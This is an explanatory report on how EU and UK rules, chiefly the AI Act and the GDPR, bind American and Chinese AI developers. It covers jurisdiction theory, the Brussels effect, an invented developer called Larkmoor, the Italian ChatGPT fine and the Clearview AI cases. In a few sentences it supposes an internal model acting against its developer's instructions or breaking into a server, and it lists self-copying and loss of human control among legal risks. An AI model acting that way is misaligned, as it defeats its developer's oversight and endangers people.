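# How EU and UK AI rules reach American and Chinese developers

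## How a law in Europe can bind a developer elsewhere

The developers of the most capable AI models have their head offices in the United States and China, and they sell to people and firms in Europe. The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended it. The AI Act puts duties on whoever sells a model in the EU, wherever the seller is. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no equivalent statute. It reaches the same companies through data protection law, a law on online services, and safety tests that developers agree to.

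Whether these rules bind a foreign developer is a separate question from whether they change how it behaves outside Europe, though people often treat the two as the same in public debate.

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

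### Who builds and who buys

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries in AI development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, attributes 50 of the notable models released in 2025 to the United States (19 of them from OpenAI), 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and 2 to Europe (one French and one British).

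These figures are rough because Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. The British count of one model is probably too low, since the survey counts by organisation and lists the work of DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under Google, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

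Europe is a large market. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million average monthly recipients in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page on the company's compliance with the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI calculated the figure for that law and warns against using it for anything else, but it gives the order of magnitude of the audience in a union of some 450 million people.

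Some Europeans resent seeing their continent portrayed as a customer. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) disputes the claim that Europe has come too late to AI and must accept almost any terms for access to American frontier models. She objects to this bargain more than to the number of models. The bargain also matters for regulation, because a regulator's strongest threat against a foreign developer is to shut it out of the market, and that would also hurt European firms that depend on its model.

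### Three links between a state and a foreign company

Lawyers usually look for one of three links: a presence on the state's territory, sales into its market, or effects on the people who live there.

Presence in Europe is the least disputed link between a developer and European law. A company with an office in Dublin or Milan has staff there to receive a letter and probably some money there to pay a fine. American developers have created this link voluntarily. OpenAI publishes its European user numbers through a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a San Francisco head office, but the company has also opened an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe.

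A developer's presence in a territory matters most for enforcement. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their borders, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. So the EU can impose duties on a laboratory in California, but it cannot send inspectors there. The AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's published answers on the law. The representative is a person or firm inside the EU that answers to the regulator.

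The Act reaches foreign model developers chiefly through the supply of their models in the EU. *Article 2* covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, for payment or free, so even a free download can count. Competition law relied on a similar link decades earlier. In its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the European Court of Justice upheld jurisdiction over North American and Nordic producers that had fixed prices outside the Community, because they carried out the agreement by selling inside it.

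Effects within the EU are the loosest link that can bring a foreign company under EU law. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the same court accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The AI Act has a similar provision for AI systems, meaning finished products with a model inside. It covers certain foreign companies when somebody uses a system's output in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score that a firm in Lagos or Nairobi generates and a European lender relies on. Courts use qualifiers like "substantial" to limit this kind of reach, because nearly every large decision on a world market has some effect nearly everywhere.

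### Is a market rule extraterritorial?

Suppose a law requires a provider to test its model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in the EU. If the provider tests the model in California and sells it in Paris, has the EU regulated conduct in California?

In *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014), the legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguishes extraterritoriality from "territorial extension". A law is extraterritorial if it puts duties on someone who has no relevant connection with the territory. It extends territorially if a connection such as a sale triggers it, and the regulator must look at conduct abroad to decide whether the company has complied. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a broad extension of this kind in 2015, when it ruled that EU animal welfare rules cover the whole of a cattle transport from Germany to Uzbekistan, including the stages beyond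 the EU's border. Scott thinks the EU mostly uses this technique to prod other countries into acting on problems that cross borders, often in pursuit of goals they have already agreed on. She denies that the EU uses it to export its own norms.

Cedric Ryngaert argues in *Whither Territoriality* (2014) that the EU nominally relies on territory when it sets conditions for access to its market, but he stresses that these conditions reach much further in practice. Graham Greenleaf, an independent scholar, does not make this distinction in *EU AI Act*. He calls the Act's reach extraterritorial and counts two extraterritorial provisions in it.

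Much of this dispute is about whether to use the word "extraterritorial". A provider that sells in the EU has the same duties under either label. But "extraterritorial" suggests overreach, and governments like to use it about one another's laws. Scott points out that the EU has itself criticised American laws of both types. The American Society of Comparative Law's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) describes the practice as pervasive in competition law, data privacy and other fields, even though people often think of it as exceptional or illegitimate.

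European judges have not settled how far EU law reaches abroad. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* discusses *Google v CNIL* (2019), a dispute over whether a person's right to have links removed from a search engine applies to all its national versions. The Court of Justice refused to hold that EU data protection law always requires worldwide removal, but it left member states free to require it. American courts presume that a federal statute stops at the border unless Congress has provided otherwise. Scott finds no such presumption against territorial extension in EU law, so a developer cannot count on a European court to read a vague provision narrowly.

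### Four kinds of pressure

A developer may change its conduct because European law binds it, or for reasons unrelated to jurisdiction. Greenleaf complains that people use "Brussels effect" loosely for all of these. He is right that this loose usage is harmful, because each reason influences different companies and fails to do so in different circumstances.

Legal duty is the most straightforward way a European law can bind a developer elsewhere. The company must comply with the law or face sanctions, but only for what the law covers. A duty that concerns models on the EU market does not apply to a model the company sells only in Ohio.

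In the *de facto Brussels effect*, companies voluntarily apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard suits their business better than several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the phrase "Brussels effect", mainly had this in mind. It happens only under certain conditions, which Bradford set out and her critics dispute, and it can stop as soon as keeping two standards becomes cheaper than keeping one.

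The *de jure Brussels effect* occurs when other governments copy EU rules into their own law. Greenleaf's example for the AI Act is Chile. Copied rules can bind companies that have never sold anything in Europe, though the copying legislature can leave out whatever it dislikes. Greenleaf uses "de jure" more broadly, to include the EU's direct legal reach and its influence on international agreements and technical standards. The narrower usage avoids giving an ordinary legal duty a second name.

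The last kind of pressure comes from customers. A European bank with duties of its own needs information from its suppliers and asks for it in the contract. Okoro and Radeljić list forms this can take, including procurement questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses, requirements to report incidents, and indemnities. Such a clause can reach a supplier that the AI Act itself does not cover. The supplier owes the obligation only to the customer and does not become a provider with every duty in the statute. Their study is a desk analysis of legal texts and invented business scenarios in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, so it describes how this pressure works but does not measure how often it occurs. The analysis may also apply less well to frontier developers, because a small African fintech company has little room to refuse a European bank, whereas a developer whose model the bank badly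 wants has more.

These pressures are hard to tell apart from the outside. A developer might publish a safety report for customers worldwide because the AI Act requires it, because it wants to write one report instead of five, because an American state has a similar law, or because a large customer sent a questionnaire. It might also have published the report anyway. Anyone who claims that EU rules caused a Californian developer to change its practices has to address that possibility.

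### The regulators

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them directly against companies. It already enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against an AI developer. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Services in this class have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and face the law's heaviest duties.

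The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. The Act allows it to evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions.

Three British bodies also matter. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023 against online services with users in the United Kingdom. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has enforced data protection law under various names since 1984, according to its *A year in review*. A new Information Commission is due to take over the ICO's functions. In *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*, Markson (2026) expected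 the change before the end of 2026.

### One developer in three situations

Larkmoor is an invented company. It has all its staff, offices and computers in San Francisco, and it has just trained a frontier model.

Larkmoor begins by selling an insurance company in Paris access to its model over the internet. That sale places the model on the EU market, so Larkmoor is now a provider and needs an authorised representative. It is less obvious which duties apply to a model of this size, since the Act presumes "systemic risk", and adds safety duties, above 10^25 operations of training compute. Larkmoor also has to work out how to show that it meets its duties, and whether it would help to sign the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that the EU published for this purpose in 2025. If Larkmoor ignores a letter from the AI Office, it is unclear what the Office can do, since all of the company's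 assets are in California. Larkmoor could also decide that Paris is not worth the trouble and sell there late, sell an older model, or not sell at all. If it does comply, its customers in Ohio may or may not benefit from the same tests.

Larkmoor next sells the same access in London, which does not trigger the AI Act. Personal data in the training set or in users' conversations may bring in the ICO, and a chatbot open to the public may bring in Ofcom, depending on whether the Online Safety Act covers that kind of service. Neither regulator exists to prevent a frontier model from causing a catastrophe. AISI's work is much closer to that task, but it needs Larkmoor's permission to test the model. What does Larkmoor gain by giving AISI access before release, and what does it lose by declining? Does a voluntary test change the model that Larkmoor releases, or only what the British government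 knows about it? Could Britain, with a much smaller market than the EU's, pass a binding law that a foreign developer would rather obey than avoid?

Larkmoor then trains a stronger model but doesn't sell it. Its engineers in San Francisco use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. This is internal deployment, which means a developer uses a model inside its own company without releasing it. No European customer or office is involved. Yet even before a model is sold, someone can steal it, or it can act against its developer's instructions.

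The Commission's published position is that internal use of a general-purpose model counts as placing it on the market at least where the use is essential to a product or service for third parties in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Models used only for scientific research and development fall outside the Act. It is unclear whether a model that writes the code for a product sold in the EU is "essential" to that product, or whether a company's work on its own next model counts as scientific research. It is also unclear whether the Act would cover an internal model because it broke into a server in the EU, and if so, whether it would apply only after the damage was done. Nor is it clear how EU officials would find out that such a model exists.

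## Up to 2023: data protection law and the theory of the Brussels effect

Before the EU had a law on AI, European regulators applied data protection law to foreign AI companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there, even for free, or monitors their behaviour. Britain kept a close copy, the UK GDPR, after it left the EU.

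European politicians hoped that EU rules on AI would be as influential as the GDPR. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for AI (Siegmann and Anderljung, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Their hope rested on a theory of why companies follow EU rules even where those rules don't apply, and on a belief that the GDPR had confirmed the theory.

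### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules through market forces, without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. This is known as the de facto Brussels effect. Columbia Law School's summary of the article contrasts it with governments agreeing on common rules and with one government forcing its rules on others through sanctions. Bradford set five conditions for the effect, which Siegmann and Anderljung later adapted to AI.

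The Brussels effect requires an EU market large enough that companies would rather comply than leave, and for chatbots it is. The EU's share of a company's sales also matters, because a company that earns most of its money elsewhere has more to lose by selling its European product worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the effect is more likely where a few multinational firms dominate, which is largely true of frontier AI.

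Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish those who break them. This condition is harder to meet for AI than for privacy notices, which any competent lawyer can read. Judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon takes specialists, whom the developers also want to hire.

EU rules must also be stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect, or a company that obeys its home law has nothing to change. When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, the United States had no comparable federal law on AI, so this condition was easy to meet. But strictness is not enough. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford says that technology companies want the public to associate them with the values in EU rules, which is why they do not adopt China's stricter rules on online speech.

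Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of regulation cannot easily move away. Consumers meet this condition better than investors, who can shift their capital to another country. An AI developer can train its model anywhere, so a law that applied only to training inside the EU would mainly drive training out. A law triggered by sales to Europeans avoids that problem, but it has much less effect on a model that the developer never sells.

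Whether products are too costly to split by region, the last condition, depends on the rule. A developer can tell users in Paris that they are talking to a machine, and leave the notice out in Ohio, for almost nothing. If a rule governs training data, a separate version may need its own training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking": the two versions diverge early in development, and the company must then maintain both. Safety testing falls between these cases. A developer that has tested a model for Europe already has the results for other markets, but it can still release the model in Ohio without the safeguards it added for Paris.

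### Comply, split or leave

Siegmann and Anderljung describe a company's choice as a decision tree. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, then decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too.

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented San Francisco developer, earns $300 million a year from EU customers and $900 million from everyone else, before the cost of complying with EU rules. Tests and documents for the EU would cost $60 million a year. The compliant model would also refuse more requests, reducing Larkmoor's earnings by 5 per cent wherever it is sold. Keeping a second, unrestricted version for the rest of the world would cost $80 million.

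| $ million a year | Comply everywhere | Keep a European version | Leave the EU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earnings before EU rules | 1,200 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Tests and documents | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| Earnings lost in the EU | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Earnings lost elsewhere | −45 | 0 | 0 |
| Second version | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| **What remains** | **1,080** | **1,045** | **900** |

Larkmoor complies with EU rules everywhere only because a second version costs more than the $45 million it would lose by selling the stricter model outside Europe. It would run two versions if engineers could do so for $40 million, if the stricter model reduced its earnings outside the EU by more than about 9 per cent, or if its business outside the EU grew beyond $1.6 billion and the loss stayed at 5 per cent.

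The $60 million for tests doesn't affect that choice, since Larkmoor pays it either way, but it does affect whether Larkmoor stays in Europe. With everything else unchanged, Larkmoor leaves if tests and documents cost more than $240 million, or if its EU earnings before the rules fall below about $111 million.

Let E be a developer's earnings in the EU and W its earnings elsewhere. Selling a compliant model loses the developer a share a of E and, if it sells that model elsewhere too, a share b of W. F is the fixed cost of compliance and D the cost of a second version. Selling the compliant model everywhere is more profitable than selling two versions when bW < D. Staying in the EU is more profitable than leaving when (1 − a)E is greater than F plus the smaller of bW and D.

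Estimates of a law's cost are therefore a poor guide to whether it will spread. The Commission expected its 2021 draft of the AI Act to add 6–10 per cent to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, the draft's term for uses such as medical devices and hiring software. A study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17 per cent. The Commission called its own estimate a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies did not already meet any of the requirements. Much of this cost comes from meeting and documenting the rules for one product, so it belongs mainly in F. Predicting whether a law will spread requires b and D, which are harder to estimate.

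The decision tree also leaves out companies that keep operating but ignore the law. Doing so is profitable if the regulator is unlikely to collect its fines.

### Predictions for AI, and two objections

Siegmann, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the launch of ChatGPT. They tentatively expected companies to apply parts of the AI Act outside the EU. They thought this most likely for some high-risk systems, particularly medical devices, software for managing workers and some legal technology. Estimates put the whole high-risk category at 5–15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They expected bans mostly to remove products from Europe without changing them elsewhere, and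 noted that companies could show disclosure notices only to European users.

The draft did not class as high-risk what Siegmann and Anderljung called foundation models, the forerunners of today's general-purpose models. They still thought the draft could affect these models, because developers might build compliance into them so that customers could build lawful products on them. This would be more likely if compliance required fundamental changes to the model and the market for high-risk products grew.

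Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that other governments would copy parts of the law. A government might admire the EU's blueprint, or encounter it in international negotiations and standards bodies. Companies that already complied might lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals bore the same costs. American and Californian rules often spread through such lobbying, but Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU law that had, an environmental management scheme. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to copy the EU, and saw some chance that American states, notably California, would do so.

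This cautious forecast is hard to refute because an effect for "parts" of a law could mean anything from a handful of documents to a change in how every frontier model is built. It is more useful as a guide to where to look for effects. Most evidence on the AI Act itself dates from after August 2025.

Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the spread of EU rules could work against the EU's own aims. The AI Act takes the form of product safety law, which gives only limited protection to fundamental rights, and countries that copy the form also copy this weakness. The EU has compounded the problem by working to shape the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, along the lines of the Act. Their objection has less force where the aim is to prevent products from causing physical harm, which is the purpose of product safety law.

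In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) questions whether Bradford's theory accurately describes the AI Act. The alternative he considers is "experimentalist governance", in which regulators set broad goals and revise the rules as they learn from practice. If the rules are still changing, foreign companies and governments have no finished standard to adopt.

### What the GDPR changed outside Europe

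Siegmann and Anderljung took it as given that the GDPR had changed products in several countries outside the EU. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter tested a version of that belief. He studied the "California effect", named after the state whose strict standards companies have adopted elsewhere, and focused on the form that arises when separate standards cost too much. He used software to track changes in the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages over two years from November 2017, about six months before the GDPR took effect. If separate standards were expensive, American services should have offered Americans the same terms as Europeans.

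Frankenreiter found that most American online services gave Europeans more protection than Americans in their privacy policies. Google and Facebook, which publicly rolled out new policies worldwide, were outliers, according to ProMarket's summary of the study. Even they worded their policies so that some of the most consequential rights did not apply outside the EU. A company's practice may be better or worse than its policy, but the study is strong evidence that companies can easily promise different protections in different places.

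Prices can differ by region too. When the GDPR took effect, the Washington Post began offering a European subscription without advertisements or third-party tracking for $30 more than its basic annual one. *GDPR Freeloaders* (2018), published by ITIF, an American think tank critical of the law, urged other companies to do the same so that Europeans would pay for their own rules.

Xander Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone studied websites' behaviour rather than their policies, simulating visits to 535 websites from different regions and checking them against privacy laws in the EU, the UK, California and Canada. Some websites changed their privacy menus according to the visitor's location. The study also found widespread violations, so a law can apply to more websites than comply with it, even in the jurisdiction that passed it.

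Christian Peukert and colleagues, writing in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2022, found that the GDPR's effects spread more widely. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after, and counted the requests that the sites sent to outside technology companies such as advertising networks. These requests fell substantially, even on websites that the GDPR did not bind. The results are compatible with Frankenreiter's, because a lawyer can quickly write a second privacy policy, but a small website that uses other companies' tools may simply take whatever those companies supply.

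For AI, the findings on privacy policies probably apply best to notices, filters and user settings, which a developer can also vary by country. They apply less to rules that would require a second training run.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there. The Garante lifted the ban on 11 April and ordered measures that included an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI restored the service after committing to changes, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*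 (2026).

The inquiry continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It was the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also faulted the company for failing to report the March breach, telling users too little about how it used their data, having no age checks, and not running the campaign the Garante had ordered. It now ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

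The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It did not examine those findings, because it held that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one member state normally answers to that state's authority when its processing affects people in several member states. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision.

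The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations completed before that date, and that only continuing ones passed to Ireland. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma disagreed. It held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already taken a final decision, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators. Under the Garante's distinction, a court would have to examine the violations before it could decide which authority had jurisdiction over them. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

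The annulled fine had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The allegations remain open, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will take them up. The Irish authority's record puts little pressure on OpenAI to act quickly. Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines by 2024, more than any other member state, but the privacy group noyb says it had collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines on major companies, with billions under appeal, PPC Land reports.

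A European office usually gives regulators a company to fine, but OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also prevented most national regulators from acting against it in ordinary cases. Italy's 2023 ban had changed OpenAI's conduct within weeks, while three years of proceedings ended without OpenAI paying the Italian fine. Losing access to a market was the stronger threat, as Bradford's theory would predict. An Irish subsidiary does not fully protect a developer from that threat, because the GDPR still lets other national authorities take provisional measures in urgent cases. The Garante also restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

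### Clearview AI

A company that does not want European customers is much harder to threaten. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture and receives photographs of similar faces, with related data. Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion images.

In May 2021, privacy groups complained about Clearview to the authorities in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK. Clearview claimed that it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021), but the GDPR also covers companies that monitor people in the EU without selling anything there. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview nearly €100 million in total, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Greece fined it €20 million,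 more than double the country's previous record, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI for unlawful processing*.

Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025, according to a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia. It also did not contest most of the decisions, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview with Austrian prosecutors. Criminal law allows action against managers personally, which could matter to executives who travel to Europe.

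Clearview appealed only in the UK. The regulator there, the ICO, had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

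The GDPR does not cover activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, such as national security. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) holds that this does not exempt a private company merely because its clients are foreign states. It also holds that automated collection and sorting of data can count as "monitoring" if someone may later use the data to profile a person, even if no human is watching. And a company can fall under the law when its processing relates to monitoring that its customers do. This would extend British law to some foreign companies with no British customers, but a developer who collects web pages to train a language model is not necessarily monitoring anyone.

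The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal on 19–21 October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. The parties dispute whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether its service to foreign states exempts it. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes these points from a filing by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case.

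Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A photograph of a face does not show where the person lives, so Clearview would find it hard to remove only photographs of UK residents. In Bradford's theory, a company that cannot split its product between markets has a reason to comply everywhere. But complying everywhere might leave Clearview with no product, and it has few European sales to lose by refusing. Frontier developers want European customers and have offices in Europe, so they have far more to lose from open defiance. If the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the notice were justified, and the ICO would then have to collect the money from a company in the United States.

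## 2021 to 2024: the EU writes an AI law that covers foreign developers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft followed EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and must meet the requirements for that use. It set strict rules for software that ranks job applicants and almost none for spam filters. The rules for a system depended almost entirely on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions and sales material.

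This approach does not suit a model that can draft a contract, explain a rash and write malware, because the customer chooses the purpose. Critics complained that the draft did not deal with models like GPT, and negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the process. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), concerns that those rules could hold back European developers such as France's Mistral nearly stopped the law from passing.

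The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal deal on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. They formally adopted the law in spring 2024. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date.

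The final law therefore has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. For example, the Claude app is a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. Either set can apply to a foreign developer, but in different ways.

### Whom the law covers

Article 2(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists everyone the law applies to. The list includes importers, distributors, authorised representatives and affected people in the EU, but points (a) to (c) are the most relevant to foreign developers.

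Point (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers providers that put a system into service, which means supplying it for first use in the EU or using it there themselves. "Putting into service" does not apply to models, so point (a) covers a model's provider only if it places the model on the EU market.

Point (b) covers deployers in the EU. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. An insurance company in Paris whose staff use an American chatbot is a deployer, even if the chatbot runs entirely on computers in Oregon.

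Point (c), the output rule, covers providers and deployers outside the EU if somebody uses the output of their AI system in the EU. The European Parliament and Council gave their reason in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Without the rule, a European company could send data to a foreign contractor and get back the results of a high-risk system that never entered the EU, and both companies could avoid the law.

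The recital refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, but the article has no such limit. Read literally, point (c) could cover the maker of an image generator in India because one of its pictures appeared on a French social media feed, which Slaughter and May consider a real possibility. The most helpful guidance they found is a sentence in the Commission's 2026 guidelines on transparency, under which incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not be enough on its own for the law to apply. They do not think this settles much, because providers still don't know how to prove that a use was unauthorised. Draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough.

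The output rule covers only AI systems, not general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) mistakenly summarises the Act as also covering general-purpose models whose outputs people use in the EU. On that reading, almost every frontier model in the world would come under the Act's safety duties, since some of its output is bound to reach Europe.

Suppose Larkmoor sells its chatbot only in the United States, and a consultancy in Ohio uses it to write a report for a client in Lyon. The chatbot is a system, so the output rule may cover Larkmoor as its provider. Larkmoor may then have to mark text as AI-generated, or meet the high-risk rules if the chatbot falls into a high-risk category. But it does not have to test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents with it or protect it from theft. Those duties apply only to providers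 that place a model on the EU market.

The Act's furthest-reaching rule on jurisdiction, the output rule, does not extend its safety rules for the most advanced models. This may be a drafting accident. The 2021 proposal already had an output rule but no category for general-purpose models, and the negotiators who added that category later did not change the rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also left points (a) to (c) of *Article 2* unchanged.

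### What providers of models have to do

A developer needs to know whether its model counts as general-purpose, but the range of tasks a model can do is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which does not qualify however much computing power went into it.

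The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Articles 53 to 55 contain the main duties.

| Duty | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
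| Explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Appoint an authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Models with systemic risk |
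| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Models with systemic risk |
| Track and report serious incidents | Models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft | Models with systemic risk |

The duties that apply to all models mostly require documentation that helps customers and regulators understand a model. A developer can usually meet them without changing the model itself. The duties for models with systemic risk concern how the developer behaves. One is adversarial testing, in which the developer attacks its own model to find out what it can be made to do.

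In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council mention severe risks such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of human control. The articles are much vaguer. A provider has to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and follow the "state of the art" in evaluation, but the Act sets no minimum score, and the provider doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. Much therefore depends on the Code of Practice, which fills in the details.

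The duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a danger confined to the United States. This limit probably has little effect on testing, since a model that can help someone make a virus can do so anywhere. It gives developers more freedom over safeguards, which they can switch on for European users alone. The definition of a serious incident, however, has no geographical limit. It includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

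### The 10^25 presumption

The Act classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Lawmakers had no agreed way to measure these capabilities, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Larkmoor can check this without asking anyone in Brussels. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one:

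compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If Larkmoor trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it uses about 1.8 × 10^25 operations and exceeds the threshold. A model with 50 billion parameters, trained on the same data, takes about 4.5 × 10^24 and stays below it. The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, so Larkmoor must add the compute it uses for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

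A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their computers well in advance, so Larkmoor may have to give notice before training ends. It can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to support the argument, and the Commission can reject it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

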